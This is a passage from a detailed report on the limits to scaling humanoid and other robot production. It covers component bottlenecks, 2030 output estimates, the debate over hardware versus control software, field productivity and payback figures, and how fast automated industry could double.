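| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7x |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | 4x |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3x |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2x |

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring don't appear, because manufacturers already make far more of them than robots could use. A million humanoids a year would take less than 0.1% of the world's cameras.

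Reducers, the gearboxes in the joints, would run out first. Denain and Rivière's reference design uses six planetary reducers per robot, so the world's annual supply of 3 million is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. The supply of cycloidal reducers, at four per robot, is also enough for 500,000, and the supply of strain wave reducers, at twelve per robot, is enough for a million.

The ceilings are lower in practice because makers of industrial arms and other machinery would keep buying reducers, and a boom in capable robots would presumably increase demand for arms and quadrupeds too. Even without a surge in demand, humanoid output would reach 500,000 a year around the end of 2028 if it doubled every nine months, so reducer makers have to expand soon.

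The ceilings are also based on a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think a general move to such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. If the need for every type tripled, the ceiling would fall from 500,000 humanoids a year to about 170,000. Fingers mostly need small reducers, though, so the extra demand might fall entirely on the strain wave type. In that case, tripling the reference robot's 22 reducers would give 66, 56 of them strain wave, and the ceiling would be about 210,000 a year. Even reaching that number would require today's suppliers to make reducers small enough for fingers, which Denain and Rivière doubt they can do.

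Manufacturers could avoid much of this problem by leaving out complex hands. Moving boxes in a warehouse or feeding parts into a machine doesn't require human-like fingers. Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which suggests that better software can sometimes make up for cruder hardware. A fleet of simple robots could therefore grow faster than a fleet of dexterous ones, but it couldn't do as many jobs.

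Reducer makers' existing plans suggest that their output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which Denain and Rivière think would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Over three years, a tenfold increase means output growing about 2.2x a year, and a thirtyfold increase about 3.1x. US fighter plane production grew at a rate between these during wartime, slightly below the higher one, so the range has precedents, though they would be hard to match.

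Faster ways of making parts would help. 张 (2026), in *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*, reports on a discussion among component makers preparing for humanoid output in the millions. The head of the supplier Schaeffler in China said that manufacturers usually machine one type of robot reducer, which is slow. Schaeffler now stamps it with a press instead. He also complained that a single robot joint still needs dozens of bolts. These are ordinary manufacturing problems, and engineers in other industries have solved many like them, but each part has to be redesigned and tested before it can be produced by the million.

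Another speaker, from the robot company 翼菲智能, said that firms trying to move to mass production often have to develop some components themselves, because those on the market don't perform well enough. Denain and Rivière count parts by type and assume that existing factories make the right versions, so their ceilings don't account for this problem.

The other parts in the table could also limit production. At 10 million humanoids a year, the supply of torque sensors, encoders and roller screws would each need to grow about sevenfold or eightfold, while the supply of reducers would need to grow twentyfold. The true gaps may be smaller, since the world totals for these parts are probably underestimates. But a robot can't be finished if any of these parts is missing, and the more parts that have to scale up at once, the more likely it is that one falls behind.

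### The estimate for 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts into a timetable. Companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, and parts shortages ease only after the first year or so. That leaves about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030. These are their estimates of the yearly production rate by then:

| Robot type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Close to the limit |
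|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Making more than 15 million humanoids a year would require almost everything to go well, especially the supply of reducers, and the robots would probably have to lack dexterous hands. Quadrupeds need fewer small precision reducers than humanoids and are already produced in larger numbers. Drone production can grow fastest because it doesn't need purpose-built factories, but making a billion drones a year would still require far more propellers than the world makes.

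The humanoid estimate is lower than the 10 to 30 million that Denain and Rivière derived from past shocks. It is more convincing because it is close to the 1.4 to 18 million that results from applying the actual wartime growth rates. The label "clearly achievable" still seems a little too strong, because that figure depends on the assumed rate of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and on suppliers carrying out their plans. The upper half of the plausible range also looks hard to reach if other factories take as long to get to full production as Tesla expects Fremont to.

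Forecasters who don't assume a demand shock expect much less. By October 2025, 23 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had estimated that companies would sell about 3.5 million humanoids for household work in total before 2031 (*How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally*, 2024). The estimate comes from a small group and leaves out humanoids for other work.

### Why Todd expects a billion

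Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives a much higher figure in his 2025 post *How quickly could robots scale up?* He thinks converted car factories could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps reaching that rate in under five years.

Todd bases his estimate on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kilograms each they weigh 135 billion kilograms in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. Todd assumes that a converted factory could produce half as much weight in robots as it did in cars, which gives about 840 million robots a year. He rounds this up to a billion. Like Denain and Rivière's estimate, the figure doesn't account for any help from AI or the robots.

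Todd also explains why buyers would want so many. In solar energy, costs fell by about 20% with every doubling of production. He applies the same rate to humanoids, starting from a cost of $100,000 each when production is 10,000 a year. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to around $10,000. He thinks it could eventually fall to about $2,000, because a humanoid contains a tenth of the material in a car.

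The starting price is already out of date, since the average humanoid now sells for just under $30,000. Growth from 50,000 humanoids a year to 10 million is about 7.6 doublings, which would cut that price to about $5,500 at Todd's rate. He notes that costs in other industries have fallen by 5% to 40% per doubling, and those rates would give prices of about $20,000 and $600. The forecast is therefore very uncertain, but this hardly affects the argument about demand, since even $20,000 is less than a year's pay for most workers in rich countries. It is less clear whether the robot can do the job.

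Running costs could also be low. By Todd's figures, a $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour in hardware, about the same in maintenance, and 3 cents in electricity. The AI could cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but he expects that cost to become negligible within six years as algorithms improve. Maintenance may be his most optimistic assumption, because he compares it with the cost of maintaining a car, and most cars are parked nearly all day.

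Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2030 is about a hundredth of Todd's. The five-year horizon explains some of the difference, but most of it is because Todd counts kilograms of manufactured goods, while Denain and Rivière count particular parts. Making a billion of their reference humanoids a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times current annual output. A car plant can press steel, paint it and bolt things together, but it doesn't have the machines to make those reducers. A commenter on Todd's post objects that the final factory is rarely the bottleneck, because car plants depend on many layers of nearby suppliers. Tesla's difficulties with Optimus support this objection, although Tesla expects to solve them.

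Todd also implicitly disagrees with Denain and Rivière about how much a converted factory could make. Todd assumes about ten robots for each car, because robots are so much lighter, while Denain and Rivière's output per square foot implies about one. If car plants make 0.1 cars a year per square foot and humanoid factories make 0.09 robots, converting every car plant in the world would give about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure.

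Tesla's Fremont factory could help settle this. Tesla's investor updates used to list the capacity of the Model S and Model X line as 100,000 cars a year, so making a million robots a year in the same space would match Todd's ratio almost exactly. Musk's long-term target for a second plant, in Texas, is 10 million robots a year from one site. By Denain and Rivière's calculation, that output would take about 20 sites. If Tesla reaches even half of its Fremont target, Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures will look much too cautious, and parts will matter even more relative to buildings.

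Todd's figure is more useful as a rough measure of how much industry there is to convert than as a forecast for a particular year, because reaching it would mean giving up car production and rebuilding the supply of precision parts at the same time. He admits that this could take much longer. If companies couldn't use car factories and output doubled every year from 10,000 robots a year, it would take 17 years to reach a billion. If output instead started from 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and doubled every year, it would reach a billion in the second half of 2037.

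### From robots to workers

Building a large fleet takes time even after annual production reaches a high rate. If output stayed near 200,000 humanoids a year through 2028 and then grew at a constant percentage rate to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, manufacturers would have made only about 5 million from 2028 through 2030. The fleet would reach 10 million around the middle of 2031. If output doubled every year after 2030 and few robots wore out, the fleet would pass 100 million around the end of 2033 and a billion in early 2037.

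Those dates are six and nine years after the demand shock. In the debate with Cotra, Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years starts earlier, with the first fully capable prototype, so it includes the time needed to make the robot cheap and easy to repair. Denain and Rivière assume that work is already done when orders jump.

The number of robots also says little about how much work they can do. A common unit is the worker-equivalent, the amount of robot work that replaces one full-time human worker:

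worker-equivalents = robots × (robot hours ÷ human hours) × relative productivity

Relative productivity is how much a robot gets done in an hour compared with a person. Suppose a robot works 20 hours a day, seven days a week, and spends the rest of the time charging or under repair. That is 140 hours a week, about three times as long as a person who works 47 hours. If the robot is half as productive per hour as a person, 10 million robots do the work of 10 million × 3 × 0.5 = 15 million people.

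China has about 123 million manufacturing workers, counting the self-employed. Under the same assumptions, the table compares one year's humanoid output with that workforce, as if every robot went to a Chinese factory.

| Humanoids made in a year | Worker-equivalents | Compared with China's manufacturing workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | 2.3–4.5 million | 2–4% |
| 5–10 million | 7.5–15 million | 6–12% |
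| 15 million | 22.5 million | 18% |
| 1 billion (Todd) | 1.5 billion | 12 times as large |

The productivity figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. Ten million robots that worked twice a person's hours at a fifth of the speed would replace 4 million people. If they worked 3.5 times a person's hours at human speed, they would replace 35 million. Productivity would also vary by job. A robot might be nearly as productive as a person at stacking crates but useless at wiring a fuse box. Owners would first use robots for the jobs they did best, so average productivity would fall as the fleet spread to harder jobs.

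The hours ratio has limits too, because a robot can work at night only if the rest of the factory is running, with materials arriving and someone available to fix breakdowns. One robot could replace up to three people at the same workstation in a plant that already runs three shifts, but it might replace only one on a building site that closes at six.

Robots also accumulate from year to year. If humanoids lasted three years, as Todd assumes, making 10 million a year would eventually sustain a fleet of 30 million, which would do the work of 45 million people on the same assumptions. That is more than a third of China's manufacturing workforce, but a small fraction of the billions of people who do physical work worldwide.

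## Are robots held back by their bodies or by the AI that controls them?

Cheap robots are worth far more if software limits them than if their bodies do. If a humanoid already has the joints and hands for factory work and lacks only an AI that can use them, a software update could make each one sold today able to do that work. China's factories would then be creating a hardware overhang, a stock of robots that becomes useful once the AI is good enough. If the bodies are too weak or fragile, or have too little sense of touch, better AI couldn't fully use them, and manufacturers would first have to design and build new ones.

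Weak software makes it hard to tell whether robots are held back by their bodies or by their AI. Nobody can see how much a body can do until something controls it well, and, as Binder points out, companies have little reason to build a better body than their software can use.

### Robots with a person in control

Teleoperation partly avoids this problem. A person steers the robot from a distance, often with a headset and hand controllers, so the robot has human judgement but only its own arms, hands and sensors. If it completes a task this way, its body is good enough for that task.

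People have long operated machines remotely in places they can't go, such as the seabed. More recently, a remote operator used NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. An early version cooked a steak dinner. NEO is much less capable when its own software controls it. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, it will reach buyers with only basic autonomy, and they can book remote human help for unfamiliar or complicated jobs.

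A reader's comment on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that after an intelligence explosion, no robot would be harder to use than a teleoperated one is today. People learn to steer an unfamiliar robot in hours, and an AI much more capable than people should be at least as good at it.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra compares robots with self-driving cars, where she thinks control was also the bigger obstacle. Cars were good enough for human drivers long before software could drive them. But the comparison is weakest on physical contact. Ryan Julian, a robotics researcher interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, points out that a self-driving car has one job and must do it without touching anything. A general-purpose robot has to touch things to be useful, and contact makes the physics much harder.

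Teleoperation also leaves much untested. The household demonstrations are slow and clumsy, and none involves digging, power tools or heavy loads. Cooking a steak dinner doesn't show whether the robot would still work after a year of regular use.

### How much of the work needs hands

Robots' poor hands would matter less if most work didn't need good ones. Binder estimated how much work needs good hands in an economy whose machines build more of themselves.

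He started from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. He replaced all the human labour in them with chips and robots at his own estimated costs, then calculated which industries such an economy would need to reproduce itself. These are mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry, and the economy would not need waiters, teachers or lawyers. He then split the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, a US database of what each job involves, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it. He sorted the tasks by what it would take to automate them.

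| Kind of task | Share of the labour | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a distance | just over half | software |
| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% | sensors and an AI at the controls |
| Perception, such as reading a gauge or checking a part | 8% | fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | robots |

About half of the movement and dexterity work is in factories, where engineers can design the building around the machines. Another 32% is outdoors, and the remaining 18% is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers the hardest to automate. Breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in cramped places, though maintenance and repair is only about 6% of all the labour.

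The breakdown suggests that AI could raise output even without new robots. If software and sensors did everything except the manual third of the work, and the same workers did manual tasks all day, they could in principle do about three times as much. In practice, some workers would need training, and some would be in the wrong place.

Binder estimates that today's machines, with AGI in control, could do all but a few percent of the manual work. This is a guess, because he judged the tasks as a group rather than one by one. He writes that the rigorous approach for construction would be to rate each task from already demonstrated to truly hard, then ask whether another building method could avoid the hard ones. He expects the failures to be mostly in work done by feel where nobody can see, and in routing floppy things such as cables.

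A few percent of the work could still matter a great deal. Cotra and Lee discuss a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work. Lee points out that somebody still has to be at the mine for the other 1%, and that the same is true of every logging site and telephone pole. The share of workers that machines could replace doesn't show whether the whole system would run without the rest. Binder answers that people would still be available for the hardest tasks while the economy expanded. That works for industrial growth, but not for AI systems that have to manage without people.

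### Touch, strength and wear

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the best-known case that robots' bodies, especially their hands, are far from ready in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long.

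She did light the match, though. Binder draws the opposite lesson from similar evidence, that intelligence makes up for a lot of missing touch. People with permanently numb fingers learn to guide their hands by eye, and some people with amputated arms farm, weld and do building work with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers worked by a cable. But a worker who takes four times as long produces a quarter as much, and a factory owner might not want a robot that slow.

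Robot makers are also adding touch sensors. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with over 1,000 sensors per fingertip, which matches the human count. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* claims that the company's robot uses touch sensors and palm cameras to pick out single pills and push exact doses from a syringe. These demonstrations are good evidence that robots can feel, but they don't give a success rate.

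Brooks also argues that adding sensors alone wouldn't be enough. Machine learning worked for speech partly because telephone engineers already knew which parts of a sound people need to understand it. Nobody has done the same for touch, which people can't yet record and replay as they do sound. He therefore thinks that companies training robots on video of human hands are using the wrong data. Brooks is usually cited for the view that bodies are the problem, but this part of his argument is about how to train the controller.

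Robot hands are also weak. Inference Magazine quotes figures from the newsletter Construction Physics, in which an average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can hold 9, and the Shadow hand, billed as the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, can hold 4. Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use.

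Factories can often avoid the problem. An engineer can bolt a welding torch to a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to grip it, and some industrial arms can lift over two tonnes. Lee concedes to Cotra that cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs. Factories may also adopt better hands without adopting humanoids. Rui (2026), in *China's Humanoid Robots Aren’t Ready*, reports from visits to Chinese robotics companies that most of the new hands are going onto ordinary factory arms. One hand with 38 independent movements cost $85,000, nearly three times the average price of a whole humanoid.

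Lee's objection about wear is harder to answer. He describes a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades. If the motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth buying, however good its software. Industrial arms show that durable robots are possible, but most are bolted down and plugged in. A humanoid has to carry its own power and keep its balance using many more joints.

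The longest runs on record are encouraging but short. Figure's previous control system, Helix 02, ran a logistics operation on its own for 200 hours, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). An older Figure robot worked about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant. In calculating running costs, Todd assumed that a robot would work day and night for three years, or about 26,000 hours.

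Better AI would speed up the redesign of weak parts only to a point. Inference Magazine argues that simulation is a poor substitute for a month of hard use in testing whether a material lasts. China's manufacturing scale can help because its engineers can test many robots at once, close to the factories that make the parts.

### What robots achieved at work in 2026

Productivity figures for humanoids are scarce, and nearly all come from the companies that make them. One of the least flattering comes from UBTech, whose brand chief, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times that the Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. That figure applies only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality, according to Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026). UBTech hopes to reach 80% in 2027.

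Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots handle fabric in clothing factories, claims a 97% success rate at separating pieces of cloth, for one fabric and one type of product, and says the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months (Xinhua, *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026). But in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), published six weeks earlier, Aitu's chief executive said the robot was 20 to 30% as efficient as a worker. The reporter watched the robot take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table.

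Robots do much better on very narrow jobs. Xinhua also reports that the G2, a robot made by PIABOT Robotics, cut threads into holes in seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per part and the robot as little as 12.9, so at its fastest it made 40% more parts an hour. In an electronics factory, another G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. One error-free shift doesn't prove that the robot never fails, since a robot that averaged one failure a shift would still get through more than a third of its shifts without an error.

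The G2 results are some of the better evidence that control is the main limit. The robot's body was fast and precise enough when the task never changed, but Aitu's general manager says a robot trained on one material may struggle with another. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) similarly describes generalisation to new places and objects as a bigger challenge than agility. However, ordinary industrial arms have done jobs like threading identical holes for decades.

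The largest published test of generalisation is Figure's, from September 2026. Robots running its newest control system, Helix 2.5, made beds, folded towels and picked up toys in 30 homes they had never entered. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. 张 gives 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. Infobae describes strict rules: the robot had to finish the whole task, with a limit of three minutes per towel, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent scientists have reviewed them. A 44% failure rate would be unacceptable in a human cleaner, but a few years ago a robot could do very little in an unfamiliar bedroom.

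BMW's pilot is the longest factory record. Over ten months in 2025, the robot positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding, or one about every 50 seconds. BMW first had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's mobile network. Brooks warns that full-sized walking robots are dangerous to stand near because they use a lot of energy to stay balanced, and some of that energy goes into the fall when they lose their balance.

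Most factory robots also still need people around them. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that someone has to change the Walker S2's hands between tasks. The reporter who saw Aitu's robot found that the humanoids at a Zeekr car factory had gone back to the laboratory for tuning. Other manufacturers usually gave the same excuse when the reporter asked to visit.

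Sales are a poor measure of how many robots do useful work. Marco Wang, an analyst at Interact Analysis, said in January that most Chinese humanoids go to government research centres and that most industrial uses are trials. Chinese ministries want the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of the year. BYD plans to put over 20,000 of its own into its factories in 2026, and a sewing-machine maker has ordered 2,000. If these plans succeed, factory work would become a large part of the market within a year.

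### When a free robot costs too much

A simple calculation shows why productivity matters more than price. The saving from each hour a robot works is

saving per hour = human wage × robot productivity − upkeep

where productivity is again relative to a person's, and upkeep covers repairs, electricity and software. Suppose the wage is $30 an hour and upkeep is $4. At 10% of human productivity, the robot does $3 worth of work and costs $4 to run. It loses a dollar an hour even if the manufacturer gives it away. It breaks even at about 13%.

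The table shows how long a $30,000 robot would take to pay for itself if it worked two shifts a day, or 4,000 hours a year.

| Robot's productivity | Saving per hour | Hours to repay $30,000 | Time at two shifts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$1 | never | never |
| 20% | $2 | 15,000 | 3 years 9 months |
| 30% | $5 | 6,000 | 18 months |
| 50% | $11 | 2,700 | 8 months |
| 80% | $20 | 1,500 | 4 to 5 months |
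| 100% | $26 | 1,150 | 3 to 4 months |

Halving the price of a robot with 20% productivity would cut its payback time from 15,000 hours to 7,500. At the original price, better control that raised its productivity to 30% would cut the payback time even more, to 6,000 hours. Above about 50% productivity, the robot pays for itself so quickly that its price hardly matters.

Whether a robot pays for itself also depends on how long it lasts. One that lasted three years at two shifts a day would work 12,000 hours, which isn't enough at 20% productivity. If it wore out after 1,250 hours, the length of BMW's pilot, it wouldn't pay for itself even at 80%.

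UBTech's robots aren't everywhere, though by this table they should already be a bargain in rich countries. This is partly because they need human help, which the table leaves out. If a $30-an-hour worker spends six minutes of every hour fixing a robot's mistakes, that adds $3 an hour, and the payback time at 30% productivity goes back up to 15,000 hours. The robots also compete with other machines. Lee observes that for most tasks a simpler robot is cheaper and tougher, and can do 90% of the job if a person puts the box of parts next to it.

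Low wages make it harder for robots to pay for themselves in China, where most of them are. If a worker costs $8 an hour and upkeep is still $4, a robot has to reach 50% productivity just to cover its upkeep, although repairs would probably be cheaper there too. Aitu's claim of an 18-month payback looks doubtful on these assumptions. At 30% of an $8 wage, a robot that ran nonstop for 18 months would do about $31,500 worth of work before any upkeep. It could pay for itself that quickly only if it were much cheaper than the average humanoid, hardly ever broke down, or had become much faster between the two interviews.

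### Do more robots make better software?

Cheap robot bodies would be worth more than the table suggests if using them improved the software. UBTech's Tam describes a cycle in which putting more robots to work produces more data, which makes the robots better. If he is right, China's lead in making robot bodies could also give it a lead in the AI that controls them.

Robots are usually trained on recordings of a robot doing a task under human control. The recordings pair camera footage with the robot's joint movements, and a neural network learns to imitate them. Collecting them is slow. At a UBTech data centre in the city of Liuzhou, Rui found that each task takes 200 to 300 hours of human demonstration, much of it unusable. Another centre, in Cixi, has 40 robots and expects to produce over 90 hours of effective training a day, enough for about one new task every three days at Liuzhou's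 rate. Liuzhou's government plans to sell its data to other robot companies. When Rui asked whether data from one company's robots would work on another's, the attitude was that somebody could solve that later.

The recordings also leave a lot out. Brooks endorses his colleague Benjie Holson's list of their faults: operators feel no force at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and get no sense of touch. Holson guesses that the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for handling towels but not for fitting a plug.

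Julian raises two problems with the circle itself. A robot has to be good enough to be worth deploying before it can collect any data at work, and the variety of that data matters far more than the quantity. A robot learns very little from a million recordings of the same movement in the same place, but a profitable business puts a hundred identical robots on the same job. He wants a few examples of many different tasks, which is the most expensive way to collect data. Julian also observes that Chinese robot companies tend to judge themselves by how many robots they make and often leave the AI to partners.

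The best-measured gain so far came from videos of people. Леви explains in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* that Figure collects videos of everyday tasks through a phone app and wearable cameras. It adds about 35 minutes of video every second, or around 50,000 hours a day, more than 500 times what Cixi expects from its robots. The two kinds of data aren't equivalent, because a video of a hand doesn't record the force it used or how a robot's motors should move.

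To test whether the videos helped, Figure trained two versions of Helix 2.5 that differed only in whether they had first learned from the videos. The one that had learned from them succeeded in 56% of attempts in the 30 homes, compared with about 9% for the one that hadn't. Helix 2.5 also matched its predecessor's success rate at a single familiar site with half as much task data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

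This is good evidence that more data help robots cope with new homes and new objects, but it doesn't show whether more data help with new tasks. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, Figure had already trained the robots in bed-making, towel-folding and tidying at other locations. The robots weren't tested on chores they hadn't been trained to do, such as washing a window. A factory would still have to teach a robot any new job.

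Training on human video may not remove the need for robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues trained control systems on increasingly varied robot data, then tested them with and without human video. The video helped only once the robot data were large and varied enough. On that evidence, a country with many robots in varied workplaces would have an advantage, but ten thousand robots stacking boxes would add little. Rui came back impressed by how much of Chinese industry is helping to train robots, but expects simulation, video and generated data to replace the demonstration centres.

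Simulation already works well for movement. One Chinese humanoid learned to do a cartwheel from videos, using less than ten hours of computing. Balance depends mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can model accurately, so a robot can learn acrobatics without a large fleet of robots. Simulating how cloth slips or a screw catches is much harder, which is why the same companies can show robots that dance well but have trouble handling a shirt.

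### How big is the overhang?

Too few humanoids exist for better software alone to add much labor. If perfect software let each of the roughly 54,000 shipped from January 2025 to September 2026 replace three workers, they would do the work of about 160,000 people, or 0.13% of China's manufacturing workforce. Many couldn't replace three workers even with perfect software, because they are child-sized models for laboratories and classrooms.

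Industrial arms are a better candidate than humanoids for gains from better software. Nearly half of the world's arms are in China, and most repeat a fixed set of movements. Programming and fitting an arm for a new job can cost several times as much as the arm, so factories use them mainly for long runs of identical products. Software that let an arm adapt to a new job on its own would remove much of that cost. The gain per arm would be smaller than for an idle humanoid because the arms are already in use, but there are about ninety times as many arms as humanoids, and they have the strength and durability that humanoids lack.

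Idle humanoids are unlikely to pile up in large numbers, because few companies will keep buying robots that lose money. Subsidies and research budgets can support tens of thousands of sales, but probably not millions. If control stays poor, humanoid output will level off well before it reaches the numbers forecast for 2030. When better software arrived, China would mostly have the means to make robots, such as assembly lines that could run more shifts and suppliers who already know how to make cheap gearboxes.

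## How fast could robots and factories multiply once machines do the work?

Automated industry could probably double its output about once a year at best, and every two to four years on less favourable assumptions. Physical output now takes decades to double. The 2030 estimates in the section on demand surges assumed that people still ran the factories. Once machines do nearly all the physical work, including building more machines, growth no longer depends on the number of workers.

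### Getting more from human workers

Industry could grow a good deal before that point. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. According to Forethought's version for the forum LessWrong, this could happen within a few years. They multiply a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, then round the product of 12 to about 10.

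The doubling for workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which a worker three standard deviations above the mean (about one in 740) produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. To double output, AI would have to coach the average worker to do slightly better than that. An AI watching through a phone camera could stop people from fitting parts the wrong way round, but it couldn't give them steadier hands, and on an assembly line the speed of the line limits everyone.

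The threefold gain for firms is near the top of the 1.7 to 3.7 range that Davidson and Hadshar found. Some firms do better because they have newer machines or can charge higher prices, and other firms can't gain either advantage through advice. The best firms probably also employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. Doubling the number of manual workers is plausible in a rich country with many desk workers, if they would take the jobs, but much harder in a poor country where most people already do physical work.

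Machines limit output more tightly than people do. Workers can share a lathe in shifts, but two can't use it at once. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for different working hours, and these imply that US industry could get about a third more output from its existing equipment with round-the-clock staffing, or about double if no machine ever stopped. If better management also tripled what each machine made in an hour, output would rise about sixfold. If management raised hourly output only 1.7 times and machines still stopped for normal maintenance, total output would little more than double. Anything beyond sixfold would require new machines and power stations, so an increase of two to six times is easier to defend than one of ten.

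### Two quick estimates of the doubling time

After that, growth depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways.

They first compare what factories own with what they make. US manufacturers have about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, and add about $2.6 trillion of value a year. If robots did the work for almost nothing, owners could put all of that value into new factories, and would need 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years, to build a second set. The first new factories would start producing before the last ones were finished, so growth would compound:

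doubling time = ln 2 × capital ÷ yearly value added = 0.69 × 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.4 years

Some of the value added would have to go toward replacing worn-out equipment. If 7 or 8% of the equipment wore out each year, as Binder's figures roughly imply, the doubling time would be 1.7 years.

The other estimate looks at a single robot. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months, before any corrections. At today's average price of just under $30,000, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. That is a believable payback time for a very capable robot, but not a believable doubling time for an industrial economy. Payback time is a poor guide to doubling time because turning a robot's earnings into another robot requires a factory, a gearbox supplier and a power station.

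The note's summary table inverts both ratios and gives the manufacturing totals in billions, but these errors don't change the results. The totals must be in trillions, because Binder's figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put all private equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion, and manufacturers must own more than a five-thousandth of that.

Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of roughly a year in their main text, although part of their appendix concludes "a few years". They think the early doublings could be faster than they calculate, because people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. This comparison is weak, because those industries drew their steel, power and workers from a much larger economy that didn't have to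 double with them.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up. Costs usually fall as an industry produces more, and robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Based on other industries, they guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. The number of robots would then grow about 500-fold in just over five years.

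Taken far enough, this arithmetic gives absurd results. In the most aggressive case in Davidson and Hadshar's appendix, robots end up doubling in less than a second. Living things give a more sensible limit. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that if the cost of factories or some other equipment fell more slowly than the cost of robots, that equipment could slow the growth of everything else.

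### Counting what every industry needs

Doubling the number of car plants wouldn't help much without more mines, steel mills and power stations to supply them. Binder includes all of these by using input-output tables, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used it to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

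In a made-up economy with two industries, steel and machines, robots do all the work and each new machine takes one tonne of steel. A hundred machines in the steel mills make 100 tonnes a year, and a hundred more in the workshops turn that steel into 100 new machines. If the new machines are divided equally between mills and workshops, the stock of 200 grows at 50% a year and, with continuous compounding, doubles in about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, 20 of the new ones would be replacements, so growth would fall to 40% and doubling would take 1.7 years.

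Robots take work to make too. Ignoring wear, if making the robots to run those 200 machines takes as much work as making 10 machines, the economy has to reproduce the equivalent of 210 machines, and it grows at 48%. If the robots take ten times as much work, it has to reproduce the equivalent of 300 machines, and it grows at 33%.

The growth rate also depends on the mix of industries. With 160 machines in the mills and 40 in the workshops, this economy would make only 40 machines a year and have far more steel than it could use. It would have to build more workshops before it could grow at full speed.

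Binder solves the same problem for about 400 industries at once. He looks for the highest growth rate, g, at which

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel that goes into a car. Dx replaces worn-out equipment, gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g, and nothing goes to consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate. Binder adds robots and data centres as two extra industries, and assumes all the others keep their 2017 production methods, with machines in place of the workers.

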